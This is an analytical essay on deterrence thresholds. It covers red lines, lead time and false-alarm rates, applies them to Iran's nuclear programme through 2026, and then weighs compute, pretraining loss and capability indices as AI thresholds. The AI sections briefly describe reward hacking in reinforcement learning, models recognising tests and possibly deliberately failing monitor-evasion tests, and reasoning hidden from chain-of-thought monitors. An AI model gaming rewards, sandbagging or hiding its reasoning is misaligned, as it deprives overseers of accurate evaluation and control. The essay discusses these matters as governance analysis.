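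Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Real rivals are probably less sure. Suppose a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 40%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 50%, and the chance that it would use it to destroy the rival at 30%. The overall chance of destruction is 6%. When the last of the ten steps meant a loss of 100, acting at step one was better than never acting if the chance of continuation was above 4.5%. Measures that only halved the rival's estimate of American hostility would bring the danger down to 3%, below that threshold. If the rival expects to catch up, the measures might have to work only until it does.

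## Where to draw the line: lead time, errors and clarity

An intervener that has estimated a rival's intentions still has to decide what event would make it act. If it makes a new decision after every step, it may always find the latest step too small or the evidence too weak. It can avoid this by choosing a line in advance, but only if the line is in the right place and outsiders can see when the rival crosses it.

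### What a usable line needs

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether states could deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It lists the conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line itself. The expanding actor must be unable to reach the danger without crossing the line, and the intervener must be able to detect a crossing and communicate the line clearly. The other conditions concern the threat, such as whether the expanding actor believes that the intervener can and will carry it out.

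Few lines meet all three conditions. Outsiders can easily detect and describe a nuclear test, but a state can build a simple uranium bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. A ban on "seeking" nuclear weapons would cover every state that gets the bomb, but outsiders may be unable to tell when the seeking starts. A line on only one route to the danger also fails if there is another route, as Israel found when it destroyed Iraq's reactor and Iraq started a secret programme.

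### Lead time

A line can meet all three conditions and still come too late. Lead time is the time between the crossing of a line and the danger the line is meant to prevent. It has to be longer than the time outsiders need to detect the crossing, decide on a response and carry it out.

Suppose outsiders draw a line 12 months before the danger. They need two months to notice a crossing, three to agree on a response and two to carry it out, which leaves five months to spare. If progress doubles in speed once the line is crossed, the danger arrives in six months and the response is a month late, even though nobody has moved the line or hidden anything. To allow for this doubling, outsiders would have to draw the line 14 months ahead, measured at the original speed.

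Compounding growth makes this mistake easy. If the dangerous quantity doubles every six months, a line at half the dangerous level gives only six months' warning, even though it looks cautious. If the response takes seven months, the line has to be at 45% of the dangerous level or lower. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the line has to be at 20% or lower.

Outsiders can also gain time by responding faster. The United States imposed sanctions on India two days after its 1998 nuclear test because Congress had settled the response 21 years earlier. But a response fixed so far ahead may suit the actual circumstances badly.

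Lead time also helps define the "last good chance" to act, which is hard to identify in a smooth build-up. If the response takes seven months, the last chance comes seven months before the danger. Outsiders still have to estimate when the danger will arrive, and if those estimates range over two years, their estimates of the last chance will too.

An earlier line leaves more time to intervene and may be easier to monitor. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis therefore favours earlier lines for AI, and accepts that they would delay some of its benefits. But an earlier line also catches more actors who would never have become dangerous, so how early to draw it depends on how much harm is done by catching them mistakenly.

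### The costs of the two errors

A false alarm means intervening against a harmless build-up, and a miss means failing to intervene against a dangerous one. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the earlier formula, *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*), gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), so intervening is better when the probability of danger, *p*, is above 10%.

The calculation assumes that intervention works. If it works only half the time, the threshold rises to about 18%. The nine-to-one ratio is also specific to one measure and one intervener. Two governments can agree on all the evidence about a rival and still choose different thresholds if one fears destruction and the other fears losing influence.

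### Why most alarms may be false

Outsiders never observe *p* directly. They rely on tests, such as intelligence reports or measurements of a stockpile, which are sometimes wrong. When few projects are dangerous, most alarms are false even if the test is good.

Suppose 2% of projects are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm over 10% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, the results would be:

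| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An alarm therefore means a 15.5% chance of danger (18 out of 116). This is above 10%, so the intervener should act, even though about 84% of its interventions will be against harmless projects. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, acting on every alarm results in 116 units of harm in total, while ignoring them all results in 180.

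Acting on every alarm may be reasonable for inspections, but it would be terrible for air strikes. If acting on a false alarm did as much harm as missing a dangerous project, the intervener would need a probability of danger above 50% to justify acting. A second, independent test of the same quality, applied only to the 116 alarms, would leave about 16 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones, or a 62% chance of danger. This improvement is a good reason to begin with mild measures that produce more evidence. But the second test uses up lead time, and it adds much less if both tests rely on the same informant.

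The result is also sensitive to the 2% figure, which is a guess in most real cases. If only 1% of projects are dangerous, an alarm means an 8.3% chance of danger, and the intervener should hold back.

False alarms also accumulate, because outsiders watch a gradual build-up for years. If a harmless project faces an independent test every year, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, it has a 65% chance of setting off at least one within ten years. An intervener that counts the alarms but ignores the years without one will eventually suspect almost everyone it watches.

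The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, allows for both missed losses and false alarms in its accounting. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary defines a "high" detection probability as a 90% chance of detecting that a given amount of material is missing, and a "low" one as a 20% chance. The agency usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies it must investigate. If material were missing in 2% of cases and the false-alarm rate were 5%, 27% of alarms from the high-probability check would be correct, compared with 7.5% from the low-probability check. Since most alarms would be false in either case, it makes sense for inspectors to look for a measurement error before accusing anyone of making a bomb.

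### Sharp lines and vague ones

A sharp line, such as a limit on how far a country may enrich uranium, is visible to both sides and hard to argue away. It also lets several interveners prepare to respond to the same event. But the expanding actor knows how far it can go, and may build up freely just below the line or in a direction the line does not cover.

A vague line, such as a warning against "destabilising" conduct, lets the intervener overlook an honest accident and respond to actions it did not foresee. But the expanding actor can test the line with small steps, and an intervener that would rather avoid a confrontation can always conclude that the latest step did not cross it.

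Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not need precise lines. They note that American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Much of the law also relies on terms such as "reasonable", and tax law, which mostly avoids them, is in their view particularly fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They propose starting with an ambiguous line and clarifying it through continuing talks. If talks fail, a mild early response can show the other side that it has gone too far.

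The power grid is weaker evidence that vague threats work than it looks. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the Chinese state hackers Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The vague threat may have deterred an attack on the grid, but it did not deter preparations for one. The comparison with law is also weaker than it looks, because "reasonable" works in a contract when a court can decide afterwards what it meant and make both parties comply, and rival states rarely have such a court.

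Abecassis argues that salami tactics make it hard to justify saying at any point that the other side has crossed a line, and mentions Ukraine and Taiwan as examples. Western governments used the tactic in Ukraine too, and *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* describes their "salami-slicing" in a war full of ambiguous signals. They sent rocket artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, and later let Ukraine fire some of their longer-range missiles into Russia. Russia repeatedly warned of grave consequences, but it did not attack a NATO country in response. The warnings did not stop the deliveries but probably slowed them, which would support Hendrycks and Khoja to some extent.

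Vagueness about where the line is can deter quite well, but not if the expanding actor doubts that the intervener will ever respond. Suppose the actor is sure that the intervener will respond at one of ten steps, each equally likely. After five safe steps, the chance of a response at the sixth is 20%, and after eight, the chance at the ninth is 50%. Now suppose the actor initially thinks there is an even chance that the intervener is bluffing. Each safe step makes a bluff look more likely, so the chance of a response is only about 7% at the sixth step and 8% at the ninth.

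A sharp line for scrutiny and a vaguer standard for punishment may work better together than either would alone. An American investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares must explain the holding, but regulators can decide later whether he has done anything wrong. American tax law also backs up its precise rules with a vague one that denies tax benefits to transactions without economic substance.

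### How inspectors measure a nuclear build-up

Iran's nuclear programme is a good test of these ideas because outsiders could measure much of it for years. Uranium is useful in a bomb only if it contains enough of one isotope, uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Centrifuges raise this share in a process called enrichment.

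IAEA inspectors count nuclear material in significant quantities. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines one as roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (20% or more) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The glossary also covers salami tactics under the term "protracted diversion", a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors therefore judge the total as well as each removal. When the agency works out how a state could obtain weapons material, it makes no judgement about whether the state intends to.

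In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) says people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Because the agency is chronically short of money, its member states treat any change as a political matter, so the choice of where to draw the line is partly a budget decision.

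The agency's goals for timely detection come close to a formal lead-time rule. They are based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
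| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, inspectors could meet their goal and still raise the alarm only after the state had finished the bomb's metal parts, and governments would not yet have met to discuss it. The agency pessimistically assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and conversion time leaves out the final assembly of the bomb. Even so, monthly inspections of highly enriched uranium cannot provide much lead time. Outsiders who want more have to keep a country from accumulating the material, for instance by limiting enrichment.

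Enrichment levels are a misleading guide to how close a country is to a bomb. Natural uranium, at 0.7% uranium-235, has about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% has only four, so most of the enrichment work comes early. The shares of work below come from the standard formula, assuming that enrichment starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste.

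| Enrichment level | Share of the work needed for 90% | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | about 60% | limit under the 2015 agreement |
| 20% | about 90% | first reached in 2010, resumed in January 2021 |
| 60% | about 97% | first reached in April 2021 |

A limit at 60% might look like a compromise between peaceful and military use, but almost all the work would already be done.

### Netanyahu's line and the 2015 agreement

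In September 2012 Netanyahu drew a line on a cartoon bomb. Analysts generally took it to mean about 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one weapon if Iran enriched it further. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by turning some of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel, and had 196 kg in November 2013. That month it accepted an interim agreement to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert what it had.

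Iran did not cross the line, and the line's sharpness may have helped, since Iran could see exactly what to avoid. Sanctions and the negotiations also gave it reasons to hold back, so the case doesn't show that the threat was decisive. Iran kept its stockpile below the line but continued installing centrifuges, which increased how fast it could cross. It had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013, and American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two or three months. This interval, called breakout time, does not include building the weapon.

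The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, limited several quantities at once. It capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stock of enriched uranium gas at 300 kg, and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at about 5,000. American negotiators chose these limits so that breakout would take at least a year.

A breakout time of one year left room for a response short of force. If inspectors wanted to enter an undeclared site, Iran could argue about it for up to 24 days. The process for settling disputes could take another 35, and UN sanctions could return 30 days later. These steps add up to about three months, which would have used up the entire breakout time of 2013 but only a quarter of the new one. But the limits expired, and President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about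 13 years.

The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and the one-year line held until May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States, one of the interveners, from the agreement and restored American sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates, among other things.

### From 3.67% to 60%

Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps. In July 2019 it passed the caps on its uranium stockpile and on enrichment. It resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow that November, returned to enriching to 20% in January 2021, and began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Iran described the early steps as reversible responses to American sanctions, while opponents saw an attempt to build up its capability through steps too small to provoke a strong response. Both could be true,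 since an actor can use each step to bargain and still end up with a stockpile.

By September 2022 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for one weapon by the agency's measure, if it enriched the material further. This was well past Netanyahu's line, but the open attack he had threatened did not come for almost three more years. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put breakout time at one or two weeks.

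With a breakout time of two weeks, Iran could finish between the agency's monthly checks, before any sanctions could take effect. Outsiders had let the lead time shrink until a government that insisted on preventing breakout could rely on little except force, and would have to use it before detecting an attempt. They might still have time to stop Iran from turning the material into a usable weapon, which would probably take months or longer, but that work is easier to hide than a large enrichment plant.

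The American line also moved. In April 2025 the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, but said the next day that it must stop altogether. In May he called enrichment a red line and said that the United States could not allow even 1% of the capability. Iran had been enriching for 19 years, so the United States was demanding that it stop something it was already doing. In Schelling's terms this was compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

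### What was in dispute in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Iran answered by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined Israel's attack on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

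Nobody seriously disputed how much uranium Iran had. Just before the attack, the agency put the stock enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, as Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) noted. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and a significant quantity is 25 kg. No civilian programme had an obvious need for so much uranium enriched to that level, so by the test in the last section, accumulating it was fairly informative preparation. But a state might also have accumulated it as a bargaining chip, or to keep the option of building a bomb later.

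The dispute was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to build one. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that he did not care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having one. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

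None of the enrichment lines explains why the attack came on 13 June. Iran had reached 60% four years earlier, and inspectors had not reported any stock of 90% uranium. Trump instead cited a deadline, saying he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and this was day 61. A deadline is precise and easy to communicate, but outsiders learn nothing new about the danger when it expires. Israel also had a military reason to act soon, because it had badly damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and Iran would probably rebuild them.

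The attackers' best argument was that they could not safely wait for a decision to build a weapon, because they might fail to detect it. There was enough uranium for ten weapons and the breakout time was about two weeks, so even a modest probability of a hidden decision could exceed the threshold for an intervener that feared destruction. The best argument against them was that talks were continuing, with another round due on 15 June, and inspectors were still in the country. The attack was preventive under the distinctions drawn earlier, and its legality is a separate question.

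### After the strikes

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make weapons-grade uranium, but outsiders could no longer tell by how much. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in February 2026 it told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression had made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. The agency and Western governments believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60% had survived.

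A hidden plant could be small, because a single group of about 170 advanced centrifuges might need only roughly a month to enrich enough of the 60% uranium to 90% for one weapon. The IAEA does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The first two red-line conditions, that Iran could not reach the danger without crossing the line and that outsiders could detect a crossing, therefore held much less well after the attack than before it.

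On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, or say where its uranium was. It relied on commercial satellite pictures, which showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran might have been moving the uranium, repairing the site or guarding it. Such an alarm has a high false-positive rate, and would normally justify asking for an inspection.

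The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time even the basic facts about the nuclear programme were in dispute. Trump had said that the 2025 strikes obliterated it, and then, days before the new war, that Iran had restarted it. The American government also gave reasons unrelated to a nuclear line, including regime change and the killing of protesters. An expanding actor cannot easily tell what concession would keep it safe when its opponents have such mixed aims.

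A memorandum in June 2026 briefly offered a new line. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution would have restored some lead time, because Iran would have had to repeat much of the enrichment. But fighting resumed in July. The Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that by November the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment, while Iran was willing to discuss the stock but not to send it abroad. The two sides also disagree about the law, as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, maintains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries a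 right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, against a detection goal of one month. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In early December Trump said the United States no longer wanted an agreement, and Iran's foreign ministry refused to discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the American naval blockade ended (India TV News, *Trump rules out deal with Iran*).

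Iran may not yet have crossed one line, since it remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nobody has shown that it has built a bomb. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a forum in Doha on 5 December that Iran had not changed its nuclear doctrine and that Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons still stood. But according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate* (2026), he added that membership of the treaty had not protected Iran's nuclear sites and that Iranians were debating whether to change the doctrine. *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) treated this as a hint that the policy might change.

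Araghchi may have been bargaining, since a threat to build the bomb is useful to a country under blockade. His argument would still appeal to Iranians who had never wanted the bomb before the attacks. If they won the debate, outsiders might not find out until Iran announced or tested a weapon, leaving no lead time.

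## What can be measured in AI development

Inspectors could follow Iran's programme for years because a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which they could weigh. AI development has no equivalent, so anyone setting a threshold must choose among imperfect measures: the computation used to train a model, how well the unfinished model predicts text, how the finished model scores on tests, and how much AI contributes to the research behind the next one. Legislators have mostly relied on computation. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether text prediction would work better.

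### Training compute

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, or internal numbers. Pretraining a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations.

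A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so compute gives the earliest warning about any particular model. It is also easy to write into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model's risks and report serious incidents, though it can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crossing either threshold brings scrutiny but does not stop a training run.

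The laws assumed that the most capable models would be those that took the most computation to train. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this assumption was becoming less reliable because companies were turning to other ways of improving them, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5, released later that year, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

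Much stronger evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. He also thought that a developer that didn't limit its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay.

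The disclosure covers "most" Claude models, so it does not show that every leading model falls below California's line. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest, such as Fable and Mythos, may be above it. But a line meant to identify frontier models clearly does not work well if some of them fall below it.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute has already missed at least one important case. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not apply to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* says that Anthropic has recommended a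 threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

Lowering the line to 10^25 operations would help for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in about two years, so it would fall below the new line too. If the compute needed fell to a sixth each year, the lower line would last about 15 months. A legislature that takes two years to amend a law would always be behind, so the line would have to fall automatically or a regulator would need the power to move it.

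A lower line also makes more harmless models subject to the law. Restricting the duties to large developers avoids some of these false alarms, but it assumes that small developers cannot build anything dangerous. That assumption becomes less likely to hold as the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring compute, because developers usually keep the figures secret. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's would help its competitors. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 32,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in three months. Transformer quoted an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Satellite pictures might reveal the data centre but not whether 6% of its chips were training a new model. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,200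 chips over the same period, which is why backslashN feared that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

Compute still matters a great deal for AI research because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource. The legal thresholds miss most of this compute because they count only what goes into a single model. The discoveries that reduced the compute needed to train that model may have used far more.

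### Pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does reflect better algorithms. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave the *i*-th token a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, the loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e*^*L*, so the "log-perplexity" that OpenAI reports is the same as loss.

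Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports OpenAI's losses on its main test set, the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models with losses below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses are in natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the model that solved the open problems about 47%. These percentages alone would not have shown that the first model could hold a conversation and the second could do groundbreaking mathematics.

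Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. His proposal would be close to a tripwire, because developers would be committed in advance to halting at each limit until they met a stated condition.

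Loss is useful mainly because it can give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. It also stays useful longer than most tests. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by the time of GPT-4, but researchers can still measure how well a model predicts text. And developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent.

Even so, there could be little warning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. Another improvement of that size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, almost inside Pachocki's window. If developers took more than one generation of models to negotiate the first limit, they would probably finish too late.

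Pachocki acknowledged that loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. The lowest possible loss affects how the limits should be spaced. Going from 0.73 to 0.70 closes 23% of the gap to that minimum if it is 0.60, but 38% if it is 0.65. Equal steps in loss may therefore bring growing gains in ability, so later limits would have to be closer together.

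Developers also measure loss on different text and split it into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The first appears better, but both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens corrects for the different tokens, but not for the different text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset, split the same way, and got 0.819. So comparisons are possible when companies cooperate, but if every developer had the test set, one could train on it, deliberately or by accident.

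### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he argued that loss would be a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it cannot measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The models o1 and o3 in the table are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

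| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

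These figures rule out a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. He wanted to use other measurements too, and had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of loss. The examples also come from 2024 and 2025, when most progress came from reinforcement learning. Loss has since started to fall quickly again. Anthropic's unreleased models of August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, and capability scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Loss may be a better guide to the next few models than it was to o3, but three models are limited evidence. According to 凤凰网, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in capability scores, so the relationship between loss and capability is still unstable.

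Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) declines towards the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective. The finished model might be just as good, and customers would not complain because they do not choose a model for its pretraining loss. A developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about its capability, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the lie. The objection is strong because the developer need not intend to cheat. A company with two equally good ways of training a model will choose the one that keeps it under the limit.

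He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. He compared four recent Claude models on an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

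This is weak evidence that larger base models are safer. All four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2, which had the best score, was also the most aware that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk that worries OpenAI, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors see less of it. Kaplan accepted this but expected monitoring models to improve as well. Whether a limit on pretraining would make AI safer depends on which danger is greater, and that is hard to say.

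In place of a single limit, he proposed a package of measures:

- pretraining loss, as an early warning
- a capability index, measured after all training is finished
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to allow this. Developers would also wait a number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to give evaluators time to test it.

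A limit on the capability index might well bind Anthropic first, which weakens any suspicion that Kaplan chose measures to favour his own company. Anthropic's November model scored 186.3, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in their public one. A weakness of the package is that it does not yet contain a number, whereas Pachocki has at least named a range of loss in which he expects trouble.

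### Capability tests and combined indices

Capability tests come closest to measuring what outsiders fear. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) is an early account of how to choose such tests. Karnofsky was writing about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model can do X, and to delay the model if necessary. He called X a tripwire, although by itself it is only a threshold.

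Karnofsky gave five criteria for a good X:

1. It leads to harm in some plausible way.
2. The safeguards are hard to put in place, since otherwise developers could simply adopt them now.
3. The damage could be very large. He looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
4. Its description is specific enough to design a test from.
5. It might arrive fairly soon.

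His six candidates included advising a non-expert on making a biological or chemical weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

The fourth criterion addresses the problem that most tests are too easy for a pass to show that a model is dangerous. In 2024, for example, developers tested whether models could answer biology questions, which is far easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. A model that failed was clearly not dangerous in that way, but one that passed might not be either. Karnofsky therefore proposed limit evals, the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model succeeds, no further test is available to show that it is safe, so the developer should assume that it may well have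 the dangerous ability.

A developer that acts as soon as a model passes an easy test gets plenty of lead time but many false alarms. Waiting until the model passes a limit eval avoids most of these false alarms, but by then the model may already have the dangerous capability. Karnofsky suggested using easier tests as long as models fail them and keeping limit evals for later, which works if the harder tests are ready when developers need them.

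In November 2026 METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. For example, its best-known measure estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If a law had set a threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, nobody could have said whether the model had crossed it. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but METR would need people to do them too, and tasks that take weeks are slow and expensive to prepare.

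Models can also recognise tests. METR's *Notas de investigación* describe a November study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. This matters most for Kaplan's tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, because a model that recognises such a test could deliberately fail it.

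A combined index depends less on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses all the scores together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so it can compare models that were given different tests. Its estimates are still imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about seven points wide, as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and its successor in the laboratory on Anthropic's version of the index.

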